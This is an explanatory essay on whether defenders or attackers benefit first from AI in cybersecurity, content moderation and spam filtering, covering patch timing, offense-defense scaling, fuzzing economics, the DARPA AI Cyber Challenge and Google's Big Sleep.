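# Defensive and offensive uses of AI: which arrives first in cybersecurity, content moderation and disinformation detection

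## What it means for defense to arrive first

Many AI capabilities are as useful for attack as for defense. A system that finds mistakes in a program's code can help the program's owners fix them or help an attacker use them to break in. A system that detects threatening messages can screen a website's comments, but someone who writes threats can also use it to test which wording gets through. Defensive use means using AI to find and fix mistakes in software, to detect attacks, or to detect and remove harmful or deceptive content. Offensive use means using AI to break into software, or to produce or spread such content.

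The defenders' head start is the time between defenders getting an ability and attackers getting a comparable one. It is negative if attackers get the ability first. Its value depends on how much defenders can finish before it runs out, which in cybersecurity depends on how people find and repair a single mistake.

### The life of one flaw

In an invented example, a small, free piece of code opens image files. Thousands of programs use it, including one that displays X-rays at a hospital. The code reads the picture's width from the file and sets aside memory to match, without checking that the width is true. A file with a false width makes the program write past that memory, and a carefully built file can use this to run an attacker's commands. The missing check is a flaw, or vulnerability, meaning a mistake that an attacker could use. The carefully built file is an exploit, a working method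 or program that uses a flaw to attack.

In early March a researcher finds the flaw with the help of a new AI system. She writes privately to the volunteers who maintain the code, and they all agree to an embargo, a period of secrecy that lasts until a repair is ready. During the embargo the volunteers write a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. They also reserve a number for the flaw in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public international list that gives each known software flaw a common name. On April 10 the embargo ends, and the patch and the CVE entry come out together.

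The hospital is no safer on April 11 than it was on April 9, because a patch protects only the machines on which somebody installs it. The hospital's technicians have to test every change to the X-ray display, so they don't install this one until mid-June. In May a criminal gang compares the old code with the new to find the flaw, builds an exploit and breaks in. The US government then adds the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that it has confirmed attackers have used. The catalog is far shorter than the CVE list, and technicians can use it to decide which repairs to make first.

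A zero-day is a flaw that attackers are already using when it becomes public, so defenders have had zero days to prepare. The gang did not have one, but the flaw would have counted as a zero-day if they had found the false-width trick in February and used it in secret.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

Suppose the AI system was already running in January, inside the company that built it. The researcher got access on March 1, and the hospital was safe in mid-June. Any of these dates is a reasonable answer to the question of when defenders got the ability, and they span more than five months. The ability existed in January, a defender could use it in March, and by mid-June its use had changed a system that patients rely on.

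If the gang gets a comparable AI system in September, the head start is six months, because it is measured between the two dates of access, March and September. The January date does not affect the head start. The June date determines whether this particular hospital benefited from it.

Richard Moulange, who writes mainly about defense against biological weapons, argues in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that people declare a defense ready too early. "The tool isn't the defence," he writes. Researchers release a model and say that it will speed up vaccine development, but nobody has checked whether vaccine developers need it, know about it or can fit it into their work. Getting access can also take a long time, and Moulange knows academics who went without the newer "reasoning" models for months because they were not on the expensive subscriptions.

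The dates can also fall close together. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, mention a flaw in SQLite, a database engine, that Google found with AI and patched before the faulty version reached the public, so users didn't have to install a fix.

### Changing the order of arrival

The idea of influencing the order in which technologies arrive goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, since the world has many autonomous powers and limited surveillance. But he thought people could affect the rate of development and perhaps the order. He proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that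 reduce the hazards of other technologies.

Using nanotechnology as his example, Bostrom wanted defense systems "deployed before offensive capabilities become available to many independent powers". This test compares the date when protection is in place with the date when attackers get access, and it is harder to pass than a test of who has a head start. The hospital passes because the patch was installed in June and the gang got its AI system in September. If the gang had got its system on June 1, before the patch was installed, the hospital would have failed even though defenders still had a three-month head start.

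Twenty years later, in *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They cited climate policy as a precedent, because advancing low-emission technologies early has reduced the harm from older ones. They proposed delaying technologies that increase risk while advancing three kinds that reduce it: defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes. This requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to change its timing, and they found that both are sometimes possible. The original abstract added that the principle can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, which would matter where attackers already have it. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), omits that claim.

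An AI system that finds flaws fits this scheme awkwardly because attackers and defenders both want the same technology. Bostrom classed developments that advance offense and defense equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them. If a flaw-finding system is neutral, any advantage for defenders has to come from getting access first and acting quickly on what it finds.

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the blockchain Ethereum, wrote the version of the idea that spread furthest among technologists. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, he credited the 2022 Oxford paper and proposed "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin added the political part. He distrusted plans that give a small group great power in the hope that they will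 use it wisely, and he wanted protection that works without anyone having to decide who the good people are. His favorite example was Switzerland, a very decentralized country whose mountains helped it survive.

That condition is in tension with the most obvious way to lengthen a head start, which is to restrict a model's release to chosen or vetted users, because somebody has to choose them. Moulange accepts this and argues that defenders should get newer and better systems before everyone else.

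Buterin also divided the defense of software and online life in two, according to how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. He used "cyber defense" for cases where agreement is easy, such as when somebody empties a stranger's digital wallet, and "info defense" for cases where it is not, such as when somebody posts a disputed claim about a vaccine. This matters when comparing patching with moderation, because hardly anyone objects to fixing a flaw in an X-ray program, but a platform that removes posts must first decide what counts as harmful, and some of its users will think the platform is the attacker.

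A year later, in *d/acc* (2025), Buterin responded to the criticism he had found most convincing, that if very capable AI is only about three years away, there is no time to build all these defenses and governments must also slow the dangerous work. His first answer was legal liability, possibly extending to the owners of any equipment that an AI system hacks into, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he favored having the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to allow more time to build defenses.

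Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, give the case for concentrating on speeding up useful applications rather than slowing risky ones. One group can accelerate a useful application on its own, but if it talks one developer out of a risky project, another may step in. They concede that market forces may soon outweigh any acceleration, but a temporary lead can still be worth having if it comes at a crucial time. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up offense, so funders have to consider what else a protective tool makes possible.

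### When both sides get stronger

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars often express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3:1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pointed out that a fixed ratio implies $6 million would just overcome $2 million, and there is no reason it should. They asked how the balance changes as both sides invest more.

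For cyberattacks they built a deliberately simple model. A system contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D. A flaw is of use to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, and the defender misses a share (N − D)/N. So the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws, as long as neither side has found everything. (Garfinkel and Dafoe call these zero-days. They use the word for any flaw unknown to the software's developers and users, which is broader than the definition given above.)

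If there are 1,000 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 100, the defender will have found a tenth of the attacker's 100, leaving 90 that the attacker can use. That number rises to 250 when each side finds 500, then falls to 90 at 900 each and zero at 1,000. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. At high levels, the defender has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe named this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also found it in a model of ground invasions, where defenders leave gaps in a border until they have enough troops to cover it.

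Better tools for finding software flaws have much the same effect as attackers and defenders both investing more. This suggests a dangerous period followed by a safer one, provided that defenders eventually find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than programmers add new ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that continued progress will eventually make it feasible to find and patch every flaw in a given piece of software.

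The model assumes that the two sides discover flaws independently, that no new flaws appear, and that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions one at a time and judged that the basic mechanism still holds. They called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous because automated tools might well lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favor the defender.

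Two other simplifications matter more for the question of who arrives first. In the model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it, which leaves out the hospital's wait from April to June. The model also leaves out when each side gets its tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their general framework covers only a single round in which both sides apply all their investments, so a defender who gets a tool six months before the attacker does no better in it than one who gets it on the same day.

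### Whose balance?

Another objection is that there is no single balance. Garfinkel and Dafoe themselves prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, specific to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Andrew Lohn, in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), lists several meanings of the term, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage and the difficulty of the work. He doubts that asking which side the balance favors is very useful, since the goal is to push it toward defense either way.

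Murphy and Stone argue that reasoning about a balance between offense and defense assumes defenders respond to a growing threat, and many do not. Large technology companies have the staff to turn a new defensive tool into safer products quickly. The rest, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", run old software with few security staff. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. This neglect may have been a sensible gamble while skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheap AI labor makes small targets worth attacking. A tool released to everyone on the same day could therefore make a large software company safer while making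 a small manufacturer less safe.

### A head start in numbers

A little arithmetic puts the clock back in. Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a body of widely used software contains N flaws. Defenders get an AI system that can find them, and attackers get a comparable one H months later. Programmers write c patches a month, and each patch takes I months to reach the machines that need it. A patch is in place before the attackers' system arrives only if somebody wrote it at least I months earlier, so the useful writing time is H − I months. The number of flaws closed in time is about

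c × (H − I)

with a floor of zero and a ceiling of N.

| Case, with N = 1,000 | Patches a month (c) | Installation, months (I) | Head start, months (H) | Flaws closed in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 6 | 400 |
| Head start doubled | 100 | 2 | 12 | 1,000 |
| Patch-writing doubled | 200 | 2 | 6 | 800 |
| Installation time halved | 100 | 1 | 6 | 500 |
| Short head start | 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

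Doubling the head start more than doubles the result, because the installation delay is subtracted only once. The relative value of faster installation depends on the length of the head start. It appears to be the weakest remedy here, but if H is only two months, halving the installation time closes 100 flaws, while doubling the number of programmers still closes no flaws. The speed at which the AI system finds flaws is not in the formula and would matter only if it fell below the rate at which people can write patches.

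It also varies between organizations, which is a version of Murphy and Stone's complaint. With a six-month head start, a company that installs patches in one month closes 500 flaws in time, while one that takes seven months closes none.

The model leaves a good deal out. Attackers will find only some of the same flaws. If their system found a random tenth of the original 1,000, closing 400 would remove about 40 of the flaws they could have used and leave about 60. Flaws also differ in importance, and patches can introduce new ones.

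A more awkward omission is that attackers can learn from a published patch where a flaw was. If 100 patches are published each month and each takes two months to install, about 200 flaws are public but still open on many machines at any time. Doubling the rate of patch-writing raises that number to 400 for as long as the faster rate continues, while halving the installation time cuts it to 100. Attackers can use these flaws without a flaw-finding system, as the gang in the invented example did when it broke into the hospital in May, four months before the gang had such a system.

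In the formula, flaws are also a stock that defenders can use up. Content moderation has no such stock. Removing 400 forbidden videos does not make the next one harder to produce, and a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories, such as allowed and forbidden) protects users only while it recognizes what people post. A head start in moderation therefore improves detection only for a time, unless the platform keeps renewing that lead.

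## Fuzzing and spam filtering: two earlier contests

Attackers and defenders both had automated tools long before today's AI models. Fuzzing, an automated way of finding software flaws, draws on a stock of flaws that can be used up, while spam filtering, like moderation, has no such stock. Defenders did well in parts of both contests without having lasting exclusive use of the methods.

### How fuzzing works

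Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin named the technique around 1990, when they crashed many standard Unix programs by feeding them random characters. They were testing reliability, and they published their method. Attackers had no reason to announce when they started using it, so nobody knows the date. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) attributes the technique's popularity to its simplicity, its low barrier to use and its record of finding real flaws. These qualities appeal to attackers as much as to testers.

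Purely random input rarely gets far. Suppose an image viewer rejects any file that doesn't begin with a particular four-byte signature. A fuzzer that guesses blindly has 256⁴ possibilities to try, or about 4.3 billion. Coverage-guided fuzzing gets around this by recording which parts of the program each input reaches:

1. A tester supplies a few sample files.
2. The fuzzer picks one and changes it at random, for instance by flipping some bits or deleting a chunk.
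3. It runs the program on the changed file and records which branches (points where the program can go one way or another) the file reached.
4. If the file reached a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the collection, so later changes can build on it.
5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the file so that a developer can repeat the crash.

If the viewer checks its signature one byte at a time, a file with the correct first byte reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer adds it to the collection. The fuzzer needs roughly 256 guesses for each byte, or about a thousand in all, plus some changes wasted on other parts of the file.

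Some flaws don't cause a crash on their own. A program might write one byte past the end of its memory and keep running, so testers add sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory.

### Free machines for open-source projects

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that could leak a website's private keys. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports that OpenSSL then supported as much as two-thirds of web traffic and ran on a very small budget. The flaw had been in the code for years before Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other.

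Technology companies responded by funding the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which supported widely used free software. Google worked with the initiative's community on OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects on Google's machines at no charge. Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) reported 150 bugs from trials that ran about 4 trillion test cases a week. One was a memory error in FreeType, a library that displays text on over a billion devices. OSS-Fuzz found the error a few hours after a programmer introduced it, the maintainer fixed it, and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix, all within a day. To join, projects needed many users or a critical role, and had to accept a 90-day disclosure deadline.

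Five months later the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day on 47 projects. It had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential security flaws (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). By May 2025 it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page.

These totals depend on volunteers, who have to write the fixes and maintain the small programs that connect their code to the fuzzer. Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing* that finding more flaws adds to this work. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached AI-written patches to some of its reports, and Google engineers review the patches first during the trial. Kilian and Ingram still want the fuzzer to find the flaws, because its reports are almost never false alarms and scanning large projects continuously with a leading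 AI model costs more than most can afford.

### What the next flaw costs

When Böhme and Falk (2020) studied the effect of adding more machines in *Fuzzing*, Google had already found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects by fuzzing on 25,000 machines. They ran two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, the fuzzers found the same flaws in half the time. But finding more flaws in the same time required exponentially more machines, because each additional flaw multiplied the number needed.

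An invented example shows why. Suppose one input in 1,000 triggers a program's easiest flaw, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the one after, and so on. If a random input triggers a flaw with probability p, the chance of finding it in n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which stays small while n is well below 1/p and approaches certainty when n is well above it. A million inputs will therefore find about ten flaws. Two million will find about eleven, and finding twenty takes about a billion. Böhme and Falk infer that real programs follow roughly this pattern, with a few flaws that are easy to hit and a great many that are very hard.

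The evidence is stronger for code coverage than for flaws. The researchers could count flaws directly in only one of their three sets of programs, which had just 25 programs. They simulated thousands of machines by speeding up the clock on recordings of ordinary runs, which assumes that machines can share discoveries instantly. Real machines can't, so each new flaw should cost more to find than they estimated.

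What does this mean for a defender who searches first? Suppose the defender runs n inputs and fixes everything that turns up, and each doubling of effort uncovers g flaws. An attacker then runs m inputs with the same fuzzer. Together the two searches amount to one search of n + m inputs, so the attacker can expect to find

g × log₂(1 + m/n)

flaws that the defender missed. Böhme and Falk supply an example to try this on. Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, runs 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five critical ones. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, which makes g about 0.75.

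| Attacker's machines, for one month | Compared with Google's 2.5 million | New critical flaws expected |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | one tenth | 0.1 |
| 2.5 million | equal | 0.75 |
| 5 million | double | 1.2 |
| 250 million | 100 times | 5 |

Böhme and Falk also get five or fewer for the largest attacker. They put the likelihood that the attacker with 5 million machines finds a critical flaw at about 15% or less. This looks too low, because their law would predict 0.75 flaws even if that attacker spent half its effort repeating Google's search exactly.

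A defender with far more machines than any attacker can thus leave very little for others to find with the same fuzzer. Google had that advantage, and a handful of volunteers gained it only when Google lent them its machines. The easiest flaws also take so little computing time to find that fuzzing many programs briefly does more good than fuzzing one program exhaustively.

This differs from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where more effort on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. If both sides here double their machines, m/n stays the same, and so does the number of flaws the attacker can expect. The two sides tend to find the same easy flaws, and the outcome depends on which side searches harder.

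Because repeating a search takes little computing, attackers can easily find any flaw that a defender's fuzzer found easily, and they can use it on every machine that lacks the patch. The calculation also holds only while both sides use the same fuzzer. Security researchers who responded to Böhme and Falk pointed out that better ways of generating inputs can cut the computing needed to find a flaw by orders of magnitude. A new method, such as an AI system that combines fuzzing with reading the code, makes new flaws easy to find for whoever has it, even in programs that defenders have already fuzzed thoroughly.

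### How often two parties find the same flaw

Real searchers use different tools and look in different places. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) uses records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group that develops them. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws that were still secret. The median for 90-day periods was 0.87%, and about 40% became public over the full 14 years.

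Herr and colleagues used 2,679 records of serious flaws reported to software makers, and counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. They first announced that 15% to 20% of flaws were discovered at least twice within a year. They corrected the rate to 12.7% after learning that Google's own testing system had generated many of the Chrome duplicates automatically, and that one person had sometimes reported the same flaw twice. The corrected rate is 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure represents two flaws out of 57, and OpenSSL's records don't even list Heartbleed as a double discovery.

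The two studies measured different things. The flaws Ablon and Bogart studied came from specialists who wanted working exploits, and their count misses anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, as a rival intelligence agency would. Herr and colleagues counted people who were all looking for flaws to report, often in the same popular products. They stopped counting once a patch came out, so they missed later rediscoveries. The search method also affects how often flaws are rediscovered, because fuzzing and manual analysis often find different flaws, as Ablon and Bogart note.

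The choice of statistic may also explain some of the gap. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public. With the steady risk they assume, that implies a rate of about 13.5% a year (1 − e^(−1/6.9)), more than twice their headline rate of 5.76%. The lifetime estimate covers only the 127 exploits with a known fate and discovery date, while the headline rate is a median of yearly rates for a larger group, including some exploits of unknown status.

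At any of these rates, most of the flaws a defender fixes are ones nobody else would have reported that year. This could mean that flaws are plentiful, so an attacker who loses one soon finds another, or that they are hard to find. Ablon and Bogart leave both possibilities open. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used the chance of rediscovery in Chromium (the open-source project behind Chrome) and Firefox to measure how hard flaws are to find, and concluded that finding and patching them does make an attacker's search harder. Rediscovery rates should rise if everyone adopts the same tool, because people who search in the same way can find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones.

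### Filters that learn

Early spam filters relied largely on handwritten rules and lists of blocked senders, which spammers could work around. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Mehran Sahami and colleagues trained software on messages that people had already sorted. The programmer Paul Graham popularized the idea in his essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002), where each user's filter learned from that user's own mail.

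The method uses Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all mail is spam. The word "mortgage" appears in 10% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, so finding it multiplies the odds of spam by 20. "Lowest" appears in 8% and 0.4%, which multiplies the odds by 20 again. "Tuesday" appears in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, so it divides them by 5. A message with all three words has odds of 80 to 1, or a 98.8% chance of being spam. Multiplying like this treats the words as independent, which they aren't, but the filters work reasonably well anyway. A filter might still deliver this message, because losing a legitimate message is worse than seeing an advertisement. A threshold of 99.9% certainty, for example, would require odds of 999 to 1.

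Senders adapted by padding their messages with ordinary words. Three more words like "Tuesday" would cut the odds of spam from 80:1 to 0.64:1, and the message would look more like ordinary mail than spam. Senders also wrote "m0rtgage" with a zero, or put the text in a picture. But hardly any legitimate message contains "m0rtgage", so after a few examples a filter treats it as stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Padding works only if the sender guesses which words look innocent, and with Graham's personal filters those words differed between users.

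### What 28 sales were worth

Filters don't have to stop every message if they can make spam unprofitable to send. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how profitable spam was. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to their own copies of the advertised websites. This let them count how many recipients visited and tried to buy something.

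One spam campaign advertising a pharmacy sent almost 350 million messages in 26 days and produced 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages. KDnuggets' *Study shows how spammers cash in* (2008) compared this with the 2.15% response rate that legitimate direct marketers reported. The sales averaged around $100, according to the Computer Crime Research Center. The researchers had infiltrated only a small part of the botnet, and the Center put the whole botnet's pharmacy revenue at about $3.5 million a year.

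The campaign earned about $8 per million messages. If sending a million cost $6, a filter that blocked a quarter of the messages still getting through would eliminate the profit. Kanich and colleagues, quoted in CircleID (2008), concluded that spammers were probably making less than people had predicted and were "economically susceptible to new defenses". The Computer Crime Research Center goes further and treats differences in response rates between countries as a direct measure of filtering, because the rates were lowest in places such as the United States and Japan, which had invested heavily in it. But response rates also depend on what people want to buy and how much they trust unfamiliar websites.

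### One filter for millions of mailboxes

A spam filter on a home computer protects one person, who has to install it, train it and keep it up to date. As people moved to webmail services such as Hotmail and Gmail, the providers took over this work. They run the filters on their own servers, so a change applies to the next message any user receives, without the user having to install anything.

The provider also sees a campaign as a whole. Suppose a spammer sends the same advertisement to 10 million mailboxes at a steady rate over five hours. Enough recipients click "report spam" in the first ten minutes for the provider to recognize the advertisement and block the remaining copies. About 97% of the mailboxes never receive it, and if the $8 per million came from messages like these, blocking reduces it to about 27 cents. The spammer can vary the text, but the provider can still match variants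 that share a link or a sending computer.

Unlike Graham's personal filters, a centralized filter lets a spammer open an account with the provider and send test messages to it until one gets through. That version may then reach millions of other people, so the provider has to notice and respond quickly each time.

### When defense had the advantage

In the earlier formula for flaws closed in time, the most successful defenses here had an installation delay close to zero. A webmail provider installs its own spam filter without waiting for users. Google says OSS-Fuzz often catches a mistake within hours of a programmer making it, before any users have the faulty version, so they have nothing to patch. An attacker with an identical fuzzer could find the mistake just as quickly but would have no users to attack. Older flaws are already in users' software, so fixing them still involves the ordinary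 installation delay.

In fuzzing, one wealthy company paid to search for flaws in projects that could never have afforded it, and the cost of finding each further flaw then put attackers with fewer machines at a disadvantage. Spammers were vulnerable because they earned so little per message that they had to send many, which also made their campaigns easy to recognize. Someone who writes a single deceptive email to a hospital's accountant has neither weakness. The email provider has no other copies to compare it with, and one success could bring in far more than the pharmacy's 28 sales.

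## Paying for defensive tools: the DARPA challenge and machine-checked code

Google could offer OSS-Fuzz for free because it had the money and the computers. Governments can pay for defense too. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has twice offered prizes for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help.

### Two contests

In the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016), teams built machines that found, exploited and patched flaws on their own. The machines used fuzzing and symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and solves for a value that sends the program down a chosen path. In the final, the machines attacked one another's software while defending their own. The contest ran on DECREE, a simplified operating system. Team Atlanta, which won the second contest, describes the first in *ATLANTIS* (2025) as a proof of concept on a "contrived computer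 architecture".

The AI Cyber Challenge (2023–2025) used real open-source programs written in C and Java. DARPA (2024) promised $29.5 million in prizes, and teams had to release their systems to collect any of it. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems had to search 54 million lines of code, in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws, most modeled on old ones.

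Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the contest from its database and the code of all seven systems. (Many of them had competed, several on the winning team.) A system could score in four ways:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the program | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
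| A correct verdict on whether another tool's warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A link between findings that concern the same flaw | up to 7 if right, down to −7 if wrong |

For the first three, an immediate answer earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. The organizers also reduced a team's score on each task if many of its submissions were wrong. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues give (almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, 13% at 40%) fit a multiplier of

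1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of correct submissions. This is lenient, since a volunteer who received a stream of half-wrong reports would probably stop reading them. But a patch was worth three times as much as a find, which pushed teams toward the part of the work that attackers don't need. Patches earned Team Atlanta 171 of its 393 points, and inputs that triggered flaws earned it 80.

### How the winning system worked

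Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, ran many methods side by side and let them share results. Roughly, it worked like this:

1. Fuzzers started from sample files that the team had collected before the contest.
2. When a fuzzer got stuck at a condition it couldn't meet by chance, a language model read the code and wrote a short Python script to generate suitable inputs.
3. Symbolic execution calculated inputs for other conditions.
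4. Language-model agents looked for suspicious places in the code, then tried to build an input that reached each place and triggered a flaw there.
5. The fuzzers took over the agents' failed attempts as well as the successful ones, since a few random changes can turn a near miss into a crash.
6. Eight patching agents of different designs worked on each flaw. They compiled their patches, ran the crashing input again and ran the project's own tests. The system stopped when one agent had a patch that passed.

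The scripts in step 2 produce inputs that ordinary fuzzing struggles to create. Suppose a program decompresses each file before reading it. Changing one byte of a compressed file usually corrupts it, so the fuzzer gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer to triggering a bug. A language model can detect from the code that the program expects compressed data, and write a script that builds the harmful content and then compresses it.

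Zhang and colleagues report that the finalists' systems found 22 planted flaws that a standard fuzzer missed, and they credit this largely to language models. In 15 of those cases, the system only had to inspect a recent change to a program, which narrowed the search. The models did worse when an input had to pass through several steps of encryption, because their errors accumulated.

### What the final measured

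Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early reports such as CyberScoop's give 77% and 61% because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws, a number it later corrected. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%. No single system did as well as these combined totals.

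Some of this ability would have existed without the prizes. In laboratory tests by Zhang and colleagues, a standard fuzzer run for up to six hours on each test program found 34 of the 63 flaws, and a minimal patching agent using a commercial model from February 2025 repaired 31. The finalists patched 16 flaws that neither this agent nor Anthropic's Claude Code could fix, so the contest did produce something new. But Zhang and colleagues also concluded that a system that reliably applied only the standard techniques would have finished in the top three. Two of the leading systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project, Wireshark, filled about a terabyte of disk space. Commercial models also improved a great deal between the semifinal and the final, and nobody has separated their contribution from that of the teams' engineering.

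The planted flaws were probably easier than natural ones. The organizers deliberately made some easy to find so they could test patching, and a few were backdoors marked with the word "flag" that a patcher only had to delete. The projects also came from OSS-Fuzz, where earlier fuzzing had already removed many of the natural flaws that a fuzzer can easily reach, but not the newly planted ones. This may be why the standard fuzzer found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C. It found only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs have more complicated formats.

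The real flaws that the systems found by accident are better evidence. DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12. Nobody knows how many real flaws those projects contain, so these counts can't give a success rate.

The patches also call for caution. Experts who read Claude Code's patches for the planted flaws rejected 20 of the 53 that had passed every automatic check. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by limiting how often a loop could run. One patch to an image library left wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The two best teams did better, with 16% to 21% of their patches wrong, but a maintainer would still have to read every one.

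DARPA gave the average cost as $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the award ceremony, defines a task as any successful submission and puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. That implies about 2,400 successful submissions for 54 planted and 18 real flaws, so most must have been duplicates. Dividing the total by the 72 distinct flaws gives a much higher cost of about $5,000 per flaw. One good system working alone would cost less than seven repeating each other's searches, but neither average includes the prizes or two years of engineering.

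### What became of the tools

Four teams published their systems on the day of the awards, and the other three agreed to publish theirs later. By the definition used so far, this gave defenders no head start, because attackers could download the same code on the same day. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the code to generate exploits, but they expect defenders to benefit more because the systems repair flaws as well as find them.

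That depends on defenders using them. The finalists' systems ran on rented clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a small open-source project needs something cheap that runs on one machine. Zhang and colleagues list other work that has to come first, such as connecting the systems to ordinary projects and agreeing how an AI-written patch should reach a maintainer. DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million for adoption, only about 5% of the original prize fund. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* reports that teams can collect this money only by showing that they have deployed their technology in critical infrastructure. This condition is close to Moulange's demand that a tool should not count as a defense until someone uses it.

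### Google's Big Sleep

Google paid for its own flaw finder, Big Sleep, and kept it for its own researchers to use. The AI agent comes from Google DeepMind and Project Zero, the company's team for finding zero-days. The DARPA contest had a small influence on it. After Team Atlanta's system found a real bug in SQLite at the semifinal, Google's researchers chose the same program to test Big Sleep. In the autumn of 2024, the agent found the flaw that Murphy and Stone mention.

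In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. Google said that only attackers knew about the flaw and that they were about to use it. Its threat analysts had seen signs that someone was preparing to exploit an unknown flaw but couldn't tell which one, so they passed the clues to the researchers running Big Sleep.

Anyone can confirm that the flaw existed and that SQLite's developers fixed it, but the attackers' plan is harder to verify because Google did not name them or publish the clues. If Google's account is right, the attackers found the flaw first, and Google then found it because it was watching them. A volunteer project with the same AI agent but no threat analysts would not have known where to look.

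### Languages that prevent memory errors

Both contests and Big Sleep dealt with flaws one at a time. Defensive spending can also fund work that makes a whole class of flaws impossible.

The flaw in the invented X-ray program was a memory error, which C and C++ allow. Memory-safe languages such as Java and Rust prevent such errors by checking each memory access or by rejecting code at compile time if it might break the memory rules. In a Rust program, the same false width would normally make the program stop with an error. The hospital would lose its X-ray display, but the attacker couldn't use the flaw to run commands.

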